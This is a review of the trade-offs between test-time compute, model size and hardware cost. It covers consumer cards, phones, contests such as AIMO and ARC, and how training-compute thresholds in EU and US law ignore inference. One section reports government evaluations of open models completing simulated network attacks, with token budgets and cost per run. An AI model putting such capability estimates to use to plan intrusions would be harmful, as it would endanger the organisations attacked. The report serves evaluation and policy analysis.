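Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, studied how best to divide a fixed amount of memory between parameters and cache. They tested Qwen3 models on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond in more than 1,700 settings. One of the things they varied was the precision of the parameters, which normally take 16 bits each but can be rounded to 8 or 4 to save space. These are some of the sizes in gigabytes:

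| Model | Parameters, 4-bit | Parameters, 8-bit | Cache, one answer of 30,000 tokens | Cache, 16 such answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.3 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.0 | 32.7 | 7.3 | 117 |

On AIME, the best use of memory depended on whether the model was smaller or larger than the 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, which takes up 4.2 GB. Below that size, memory was better used for a larger model than for longer answers. For instance, at about 3.9 GB each, the 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with 10,000 tokens beat the 1.7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits with 18,000. The larger model was also faster because it wrote fewer tokens. Above that size, longer answers were the better use of memory until accuracy stopped rising. Voting among parallel answers was also a good use of memory only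 above that size.

This threshold is lower than the 14 billion parameters in *Kinetics* because Kim and colleagues counted the memory that one user needs, including the parameters, while Sadhukhan and colleagues counted chip time and spread the parameters over many users. The lower threshold is therefore more relevant to someone with a small graphics card.

For mathematics, rounding a larger model's weights to 4 bits is a poor way to make it fit in memory. An 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits beat a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, though the two use about the same amount of memory. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on stored facts, 4 bits was usually the best choice.

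Compressing the cache helped at every precision. One method, R-KV, keeps a limited number of entries and drops those that seem unimportant or redundant. Unlike block selection, it caps the memory a long answer needs. The 4-billion-parameter model lost almost no accuracy when the cache could hold 8,000 entries.

### One user with one device

On a device with a single user, reading the parameters usually takes most of the time. Kubwimana and Huang (2025), in *EdgeReasoning*, measured this on the Jetson AGX Orin, a low-power Nvidia computer for robots with 64 GB of memory. It reads memory at 205 GB per second, about a ninth of the RTX 5090's speed. A 14-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up roughly 28 GB, so reading it once takes at least 0.14 seconds. The measured time per token was 0.19 seconds, so a 10,000-token answer takes about half an hour. Lengthening the text from one token to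 about 4,000 slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 3%, because its cache was still small compared with its parameters.

Extra parallel attempts add little time in this situation, because the hardware reads the parameters once for all of them. Writing 64 answers of 128 tokens each took only about twice as long as writing one. Processing longer answers together also saved a lot of time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model took 73 minutes to answer the 30 problems of AIME 2024 one at a time, at about 6,500 tokens each, and less than seven minutes to answer them all together. The cost, most of it for hardware rather than electricity, fell from $0.302 to $0.027 per million tokens.

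With longer answers, the caches eventually cancel this advantage. When Qwen3-14B at 8 bits runs about seven attempts of 30,000 tokens together, reading the caches takes as long as reading the parameters. The caches take up about 32 GB by the end, so a consumer card would run out of memory before reaching that point.

Extra attempts also don't guarantee better answers, even when they use few resources. On a general-knowledge test, Kubwimana and Huang found that voting among 32 answers of at most 128 tokens multiplied accuracy by 1.5 to 1.8, but many of those answers were probably cut off before they were finished. With 512 tokens each, the gains levelled off after four answers for larger models and were even smaller for small ones. A larger model can also be faster on a device like this. With a limit of 256 tokens, the 14-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as the 8-billion-parameter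 model without a limit, and took 21 seconds per question instead of 87.

### Phones and graphics cards

Phones have spare computing power for the same reason. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the part of a Qualcomm phone chip designed for neural networks. That part multiplies blocks of numbers with 32 rows, but a model writing a single answer fills only one row, so parallel attempts can use the other 31.

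Using best-of-N with a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored higher on GSM8K and MATH-500 than the 3-billion-parameter version did with one answer. The 3-billion-parameter version likewise beat the 7-billion-parameter one. With eight attempts, the smallest model was about as accurate in mathematics as the 3-billion-parameter model was with one, and it used less energy to write all eight answers than the larger model used to write its single answer. The phone used in the test drew less than 5 watts.

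However, the time and energy figures cover only writing the answers. The scorer is as large as the smallest model, so running it would noticeably increase time, energy and memory use. Hao and colleagues also obtained some of the accuracy results on a server. They measured memory use with room for only 4,096 tokens of text, so the result supports short answers on a phone, not the long reasoning of models like VibeThinker-3B.

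A search guided by a scorer has to fit the generating model, the scorer and their caches into the graphics card's memory. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge*, ran such searches on one 24 GB consumer card. With standard software, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed about 200 seconds per question to match the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, nearly twice as long as the large cloud models in the comparison took.

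Part of the delay occurs because the scorer can't start until the longest step in a batch is finished, and most of the GPU is idle in the meantime. Chen and colleagues use the idle time to start on the next steps of promising solutions. They also give the scorer less memory than the model that writes the steps, because the scorer reaches 80% of its top speed with less than 1 GB of cache, while the other model needs five to ten times as much. Together with a better order of work, these changes cut waiting times by 38% to 68%.

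### Three budgets

Suppose three users with different budgets run Qwen3-14B at 8 bits, with 30,000 tokens per attempt. One person has an RTX 5090, a university group owns eight H100 data-centre chips, and a firm rents a hundred H100s. By a rough estimate, an RTX 5090 has enough memory for three attempts at once, and an 80 GB H100 has enough for twelve.

The time depends on how much data each chip has to read. An H100 can read about 3.35 TB per second, but real systems are slower. Kim and colleagues measured 137.7 seconds for Qwen3-14B to generate 6,000 tokens at 16 bits on an older A100, while reading the data at the chip's top speed should take about 82 seconds. The estimates therefore assume 60% of the top speed.

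The costs for the owned chips use the January 2026 prices that Knoop and Holtmann give, $2,000 for an RTX 5090 and $25,000 for an H100, spread over two years of constant use. The costs include electricity at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour but not the rest of the computer, cooling or staff. The rent of $3 per chip-hour is an assumption, not a quoted price.

| | One RTX 5090 | Eight H100s, owned | 100 H100s, rented |
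|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at once | 3 | 96 | 1,200 |
| Minutes per batch | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Attempts per hour | 17 | 540 | 6,700 |
| Cost per hour | $0.18 | $12 | $300 |
| Cost per attempt | 1 cent | 2 cents | 4.5 cents |

With 64 attempts per question, the person needs almost four hours to answer one, while the university can answer about eight an hour and the firm about a hundred.

The consumer card is the cheapest per attempt because an H100 costs more than 12 times as much and produces only about four times as many attempts. This assumes that the card runs constantly. If it runs for only two hours a day, each attempt costs about 8 cents. Even in constant use, a million tokens cost about 35 cents, well above the 2 to 9 cents that Knoop and Holtmann calculate for consumer cards. Their answers were at most 512 tokens long, so many more of them could share each reading of the parameters.

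The firm would probably do better to buy answers from a hosted model, unless it can't send its data outside. At DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's October 2026 peak price of $1.20 per million output tokens, 30,000 tokens cost 3.6 cents. To beat that, the firm would have to rent H100s for less than about $2.40 an hour. To beat the off-peak price, it would have to rent them for less than $1.20 an hour. Flash is also a much larger model than Qwen3-14B.

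One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 10 cents on the SELF-POT mathematics problems. The same amount buys the person about ten attempts from Qwen3-14B, the university four or five, and the firm two. Flash did not match Opus with three attempts and a judge, so a handful of attempts from a weaker model probably wouldn't match it either. The person might still prefer the card for private data, or for problems where a program can check the answers and the card can run overnight.

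The university group could also run a larger open-weight model such as Qwen3-235B, which at 8 bits fits in the 640 GB of memory across its eight chips. *Kinetics* suggests that a few answers from a larger model may well be more useful than hundreds from a small one.

Extra chips are more useful for running more attempts than for speeding up each one. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, split single models across several of Nvidia's GH200 chips and timed them on MATH-500. Four chips made a 14-billion-parameter model only 1.7 times as fast on average, so each token took more than twice as much chip time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ran more slowly on several chips than on one, probably because of the time the chips spent exchanging results. A group with eight chips is therefore usually better off running a separate copy of a small model on each chip.

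Speculative decoding made answers faster without extra chips. A simple program guesses the next five tokens from phrases that have already appeared, and the model checks all five in one pass. The speedup was less predictable for the 14-billion-parameter models.

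## Contests and security tests on limited hardware

Some contests give every entrant the same hardware and the same few hours. Entrants choose whether to run a large model a few times or a smaller one many times. The problems are new, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is a series of prizes on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants submit a program to solve 50 unpublished problems, each with a whole-number answer. The first round, in 2024, had 1,161 teams, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. The third had more than 4,000, according to *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026).

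*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry to the third round and lists the earlier winners' scores. Team Numina won the first round with 29 out of 50, taking a vote among 48 attempts per problem. A team from NVIDIA won the second with 34, using 64 attempts. Each run in that round took about five hours, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*.

In the third round, programs had five hours on one H100 with 80 GB of memory and couldn't call outside services. Renting the GPU at $3 an hour would cost 30 cents per problem. Nitarach used gpt-oss-120b, which fills about 75 GB. It made eight attempts at each problem in parallel, and each attempt could write and run Python code. If four attempts agreed, the program stopped the others. Otherwise, it took a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts. Excluding time reserved for startup and delays, each problem got an average of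 5.7 minutes.

Nitarach also tried smaller models and different numbers of attempts:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Attempts | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 8 | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 3 | 36 (one run) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | 8 | 31.0 (average of 3 runs) |
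| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | 32 | 26 (one run) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 16 | 23 (one run) |

The larger gpt-oss model scored higher with three attempts than the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, did with eight. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and the larger one needs only 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token. By the 2N rule, its three attempts take about half as much arithmetic as the smaller model's eight, if the answers are equally long. A smaller model therefore saves little arithmetic once the larger one fits in memory. The score of gpt-oss-20b fell when it went from eight attempts to 32. Nitarach attributes this to each attempt having less time, but there was only one run, so it is unclear how much of the fall was luck.

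Changing the prompts made no clear difference. The idea was to reduce shared mistakes, because attempts that fail together add little to a vote. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, N attempts are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6. Nitarach gave different attempts different strategies, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. Three such mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38, all within the normal variation between runs.

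Nitarach's 19 estimates of ρ are no evidence about whether the errors were correlated, because the formula behind them always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, however many of the attempts were right. It gives −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight, exactly as reported. Nitarach concludes that the errors were already uncorrelated because all the estimates were negative, but shared errors may still have been a serious problem.

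### Selection, luck and training

The organisers' figures, which Nitarach relays, suggest that choosing the final answer by vote lost several points. With 20 attempts, gpt-oss-120b had at least one correct answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems (95% interval 43 to 48), and with 100 attempts on about 49. Part of the gap between these figures and the average score of 39.3 comes from the extra attempts, and the rest from correct answers that were outvoted.

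Nakago (2026), another entrant, reports in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* that the most common approach was sampling followed by a vote, and that nobody reached the 47 points needed for the overall prize. Nakago recommends having a model compare several solutions instead of judging each one alone. In GenSelect, a method from the NVIDIA team that won the second round, the model picks the best solution in each group, then compares the winners in further groups. These comparisons take time that could go to more attempts.

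Luck also affected the ranking. Nitarach ran the same system 21 times and got scores between 34 and 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. If a thousand teams had each submitted that system once, the luckiest would probably have scored about 45. The top score on the leaderboard when Nitarach wrote was 46. Programs saw the problems one at a time, so they had to decide how long to spend on each without knowing what came next. Nakago argues that this rewarded gambling on time over a higher average score. The contest is therefore better evidence about methods that many entrants used than about why one team finished first.

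The cap applies only to the five-hour run, so teams could train for as long as they liked beforehand. Nakago's team fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on about 10 billion tokens of solutions from strong open-weight models, using four machines with eight chips each. By the 6N rule, a single pass over that text takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly 40 times what one chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second could do in five hours. The NVIDIA team had prepared 540,000 training problems. Nakago found that models of about 20 billion parameters were easy to improve by fine-tuning and that models above 100 billion were very difficult to improve, at least with the data available to researchers outside the leading companies.

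Nitarach reached 42 in the best run using gpt-oss-120b without doing any training. The model is free, so a newcomer could score well with it, though it isn't small. ANP reports that 32 of the top 100 users in the first round had never entered a Kaggle competition before.

### Mathematics without the cap

In 2025, OpenAI and the AIMO organisers tested commercial models on the second round's problems. According to Nitarach, those models solved all 50 when given enough compute, while the best contest entry solved 34. The commercial models were stronger and also had more hardware, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

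At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), official graders gave proofs from a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that finding the six submitted proofs took 1,464 hours on GB200 chips and about 707 million tokens. That is 244 chip-hours per problem, compared with six minutes on an older chip in AIMO's third round, though AIMO problems require only a number and IMO problems require a complete proof. Even with this much compute, the system failed to solve two of the problems and got only one point on each.

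Spending more on a weaker model can also achieve nothing. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems. The system built on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, cost about $2,000, and expert reviewers found major errors in every answer it submitted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. A more elaborate system built on Astra solved nine for $1,888, so similar spending did help a model that could already solve most of the problems.

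### The ARC Prize and training at test time

The ARC Prize is a contest in solving visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025) gave entrants four L4 chips, which are much slower than an H100. It valued the compute at about $50 per entry and provided twice as much compute as in 2024.

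The winning 2025 team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, at 20 cents per puzzle. The next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report. NVARC built on the winning entry from 2024 and on large amounts of synthetic training data made before the contest, so here too much of the work fell outside the cap.

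The winners in both years used test-time training, which changes the model's parameters while it works on a puzzle. The example pairs come with their answers, so a program can train on them. Typically, it hides the result of one pair, rotates or recolours the grids to make more examples, and adjusts the model until it predicts the hidden results well. The adjusted model then answers the real question. This takes more compute per token than writing an answer, but the model learns something specific to the puzzle.

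Some entrants went further and trained very small networks from scratch. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won ARC Prize's first-place paper award in 2025. Like the looped language model Ouro, it reuses the same few layers, in its case to improve a draft answer repeatedly. In their analysis of the 2025 results, the ARC Prize organisers describe such networks as extremely small for their scores and say that all the important task-specific training happens at test time.

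These networks can be so small because they only have to handle grids. They store no grammar or facts about the world, and they can't process a word problem. They also have to be trained on solved examples of the same kind as the question, which someone asking for a diagnosis or a new program rarely has. A network that matches a large model on these puzzles can therefore replace it only for that task.

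Specialised software around a general model has the same weakness. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a program written by hand for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Since the model was the same in both, the high score came from what people had learned about the first game.

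The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 also separates thinking from trial and error. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A system that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 gets 25%, however much or little it computed between moves. Longer reasoning is therefore free in the score, while repeated attempts inside the game are heavily penalised.

In June 2026, Tufa Labs won the first interim prize of the 2026 contest with a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). The strongest general models had scored below 1% in March. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test cost $26,000, about 520 times the value of the compute each entry got in the 2025 contest.

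### Token budgets in security tests

Governments test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, partly to estimate how soon freely available models will have abilities that only the best closed models have now. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. Both open-weight models are far too large for a personal computer, so the results are only indirect evidence about small models.

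AISI gave every model five attempts, of up to 2.5 million tokens each, at 70 tasks that each test a specific skill. Of the open models, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as a closed model released five months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks and gave every model 50 million tokens per task, a budget 20 times as large, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

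Longer tests show more clearly how much extra tokens can help a weaker model. One requires a model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run and averaged ten runs for each model. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest models even when it was released.

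More tokens helped GLM-5.2 up to a certain step and then largely stopped helping, while a stronger model could keep using them. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular security skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, which makes long runs of trial and error more effective than they would be against a well-protected target.

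A full run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. About 70 runs of V4-Pro therefore cost as much as one run of Opus. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro's failures were mostly bad luck, but not if every run stopped at a step the model couldn't complete. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so V4-Pro is a good substitute for work it already does reliably.

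The gap also depends on which closed models the comparison includes. Kimi K3 came out in the same month as AISI's comparison. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model significantly weaker than the most recent leading models.

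## Training-compute thresholds and what they leave out

The tokens that models used in AISI's security tests would not count towards the training-compute thresholds that laws use to identify the most capable models. If test-time compute can replace some training, a model under a threshold might do what lawmakers expected only from models above it. How serious this gap is depends on the laws' details and on who pays for the inference.

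### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second would take about 800 years to do that much computation.

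The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers should include all the compute that adds to a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning, and running a model to generate training data. If a developer privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

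Some inference therefore counts toward training compute. Guan and colleagues ran long tree searches to produce training solutions for rStar-Math. A company that did the same and kept the solutions private would have to count the compute used for those searches. A user who runs the same search on the finished model adds nothing to the training total.

Developers can leave out the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, or auxiliary models such as reward models. For small models, excluding teachers may leave a bigger gap than excluding inference. DeepSeek's distilled models were trained on 800,000 samples, most of them generated by R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token. If the samples averaged 8,000 tokens, generating them took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, less than a five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1. A company that distilled a private teacher this way would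 count the compute used to generate the samples but not the compute used to train the teacher.

Someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Few people will use that much. One pass of Nakago's fine-tuning for the AIMO contest took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the threshold for gpt-oss-120b, based on its estimated training compute, is more than 5,000 times higher. Voting, search and longer reasoning use no training compute, so they can't trigger the rule.

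The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOPs as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of models above it have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, follow copyright law and summarise the training data, and free open-source releases are exempt from most of the documentation. The Commission's examples show that training compute only loosely tracks model size. A language model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, while one with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10²² because its developer trained it on about a tenth as much text.

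### Models below the line

The 10²⁵ figure is a presumption, so the developer of a model above it can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, though the Commission won't accept safety measures as a reason to exempt it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

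A model that is small or trained with little compute could therefore still come under the stricter rules if enough inference made it dangerous, but the Commission would first have to designate it. Designation depends on evidence of what the model can do, which may emerge only after people have downloaded it. By contrast, a developer can estimate training compute before training begins and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will exceed the threshold.

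The European Commission can also change the threshold. It was still 10²⁵ as of 27 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, citing a report on an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

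The Commission could raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP to keep the list of models above it short as more models cross the current one, but test-time compute is a reason not to. With the higher threshold, developers could train models with ten times as much compute before facing the stricter duties, and users could then add more compute at inference.

### American laws

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but not the compute that customers use afterwards. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers that have models above the threshold and annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not cover a large company whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations, however much inference it sells.

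New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Most of the small models described here would probably have fallen below that threshold. Fine-tuning s1 took about seven chip-hours, or roughly $21 at $3 an hour. The compute cost of such a model would exceed $5 million only if it included training the starting model, and then only if that training was fairly expensive.

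### Whether regulation ignores inference

The thresholds leave out inference after release, but the duties that follow from crossing the EU's threshold account for it because they include testing the model. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires them to consider inference compute. Its section on testing lists test-time compute among the things to adjust so that evaluations don't understate what a model can do. It also says testers should match the effort of the people likely to misuse the model.

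A developer whose model is above the threshold therefore can't rely on a test in which the model answers once with little reasoning. The duties also last for the model's lifetime, so a better or more efficient search method discovered after release is a reason to assess the risks again. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply.

The gap is narrower than the general complaint suggests, but it matters for small models. The strict testing duties apply to models with systemic risk, and nearly every model people can run at home was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. No one has to test how much a thousand attempts would improve such a model's results unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

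### Ord's argument

The best-known case against relying on these thresholds is *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord. Lawmakers chose training compute because it used to be a good guide to a model's ability, so a threshold let them regulate the few models that might be dangerous and leave the rest alone. But if a user can raise a model's ability by running it for longer, two models with the same training compute may no longer be equally capable.

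Ord then puts a rough price on the exchange. Drawing on the estimates by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson, he supposes that ten times the inference compute is often worth about three to ten times the training compute. As a rule of thumb, he gives

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. His rule gives a lower figure, about 6 × 10²⁶, which is still well above the EU and California thresholds.

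Using 10,000 times the compute for every answer would be too expensive for anyone, but Ord's argument doesn't require that, because an attacker may need only a few answers. He also considers including inference compute in the threshold, but sees a serious difficulty. The same model would be above the threshold for a user who runs it for a week and below it for one who runs it for a minute, so the law would have to regulate uses instead of models.

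Ord acknowledged the argument's main weakness, which is that many methods plateau, after which more compute doesn't help and further progress takes research. He expected this to change, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model keeps improving over that range.

Ord became more cautious over the year. In the February abstract, he wrote that inference scaling would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. In October, he wrote in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) that it would "potentially undermine" such measures. He also changed a section heading about "breaking" the strategy to one about complicating it. He added that thresholds may still be worth keeping, because heavily trained models benefit from inference too and the most capable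 models will probably still need large amounts of compute.

### Why costly inference makes free weights less useful

On the other hand, Ord argues that open-weight models would become less useful to ordinary users, and less worrying as a way for dangerous abilities to spread, if developers stopped training much larger models and got further improvements by using 100 times as much inference. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights avoids the training cost but still has to pay for inference. For someone running the model as widely as a large company does, inference would be most of the bill, so free weights would save relatively little.

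Using more compute per task also limits how quickly a new model can affect the world. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the chips that trained the model can do only 1% as many tasks at once. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord gave the example of work that might have cost a dollar an hour with more training but costs $10,000 an hour with more inference, and could at first be more expensive than hiring a person. He recalled that a preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on one visual puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve in minutes.

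In the October report, Ord adds an exception. Someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks can afford a lot of inference, so more models become good enough for that person. At the prices worked out earlier, 10,000 attempts at one question by Qwen3-14B, using 30,000 tokens each, would cost the owner of one consumer card about $100 and take a little over three weeks. Doing that for a million questions would cost $100 million, which no ordinary business would pay. For one question, finding the right answer among the 10,000 attempts is a harder problem than the cost.

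Ord's example of such a task is getting information needed for chemical or biological weapons. The example is imperfect because extra computation can't supply facts that a model never stored, and no program can check the result. An attack on software fits his argument better, since an attacker can often see whether an attempt worked.

### The reply about plateaus

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow with MIRI's technical governance team writing in his own name, tested Ord's argument in August 2026 with public evaluation results. In every release period he examined, scores levelled off as models used more tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. He concluded that the best performance still requires both training and test-time compute, and that training thresholds remain useful.

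Ruiloba Portilla estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, which is almost exactly Ord's rule. The 1.4 seems to be a mistake, because the token counts behind it differ by a factor of 14, as noted earlier. That is just under 1.2 orders of magnitude, while 1.4 would be a factor of 25. With the corrected figure, inference is a slightly better substitute for training than Ord assumed. The two therefore disagree mainly about how far the substitution extends. More inference might make up for a tenfold reduction in training compute but not a 1,000-fold one.

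How well test-time compute substitutes for training compute also varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on the harder tests. These ratios are rough because each comparison uses only a low and a high effort setting.

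His data have several weaknesses. The models come from different developers, so the ones with more training compute may also have had better data and training methods. Most developers don't publish their training compute, so the figures are estimates. The tests mainly cover science and other subjects with checkable answers. He measured only token use in single runs and left repeated sampling for later work, so we can learn little from his plateaus about someone with a proof checker, who can keep sampling until an attempt passes.

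The plateaus may also move, since newer models could use more tokens on most of the tests before their scores stopped rising. Prices are falling too. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests falls by a factor of 73 a year, although the estimate varies widely with the method. Another of his calculations gives a factor of 27, which would still cut the cost of a $2,000 job to about $74 after a year.

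He takes Ord's other argument more seriously, which is that developers can use heavy inference to write better training data and then train the next model on it. The EU would count that compute if the data stayed private. But Ord points out that EU oversight applies only when a developer puts the model on the EU market, so a company could improve its internal models this way without outsiders knowing.

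### Thresholds as a first filter

The best case for keeping the thresholds is that they can filter which models get a closer look, even if they don't measure danger precisely. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argued for this use in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). Developers can estimate training compute in advance, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Because training a leading model costs millions of dollars, a high threshold also exempts universities and small companies.

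Pistillo and colleagues recognized that inference complicates training-compute thresholds. They note that methods applied after training, including better prompts, can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as an increase of more than 20 times. They considered also counting the compute used for a single answer, but thought it impractical because developers rarely publish the data and researchers know less about how that compute affects ability. They recommend combining the threshold with further tests and a way to update it.

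A capability test would be a more direct measure, but regulators need a way to choose which models to test thoroughly. Thousands of open models exist, and setting up a test with many attempts and a good verifier takes effort for each one. A compute threshold narrows the list with almost no effort. It works badly only if people treat a model's absence from the list as evidence of safety.

### The "Inference Gap" and DeepSeek-R1

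A poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning takes a stronger line. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, argues that changes in how people run models have made governance based on training out of date, and describes three gaps:

- Models below a threshold can match more heavily trained ones by using extra inference.
- Tests with a fixed amount of inference don't show what a model can do when a user later gives it more.
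- Outsiders often can't see a model's reasoning, and the visible text may not reflect what actually determined the answer.

Caparelli Piochi suggests adding three measures to the EU's Code of Practice, one for each gap. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that users can set for one call, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep full records of the reasoning in high-risk uses for auditors to read on request.

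The poster's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of training, about a third of the EU's threshold. Liu and colleagues' estimate for the same model, 5.96 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, would put it well above the threshold. They seem to have counted all 671 billion parameters for every training token instead of the 37 billion that the model uses for each one, so the lower estimate is much closer to the compute DeepSeek used.

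R1 shows that a very capable model can be below the threshold, but it is weak evidence that inference was the reason. o1 also reasons at length, so extra inference alone can't explain why R1 caught up with it. Efficient training probably explains more, but OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, so the two can't be compared directly. R1 is also a large model. At 8 bits per parameter it needs about 671 GB of memory, more than the 640 GB on eight H100s.

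Memory and training compute are quite separate, as these models show. The training-compute estimates for the gpt-oss models are Epoch AI's, as cited in MIRI's post, and the estimate for Qwen3-14B applies the 6N rule to 36 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Training FLOPs | Share of the EU's line | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 × 10²³ | 5% | One consumer card |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 × 10²⁴ | 30% | One consumer card |
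| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | More than eight H100s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ | 50% | One H100 |

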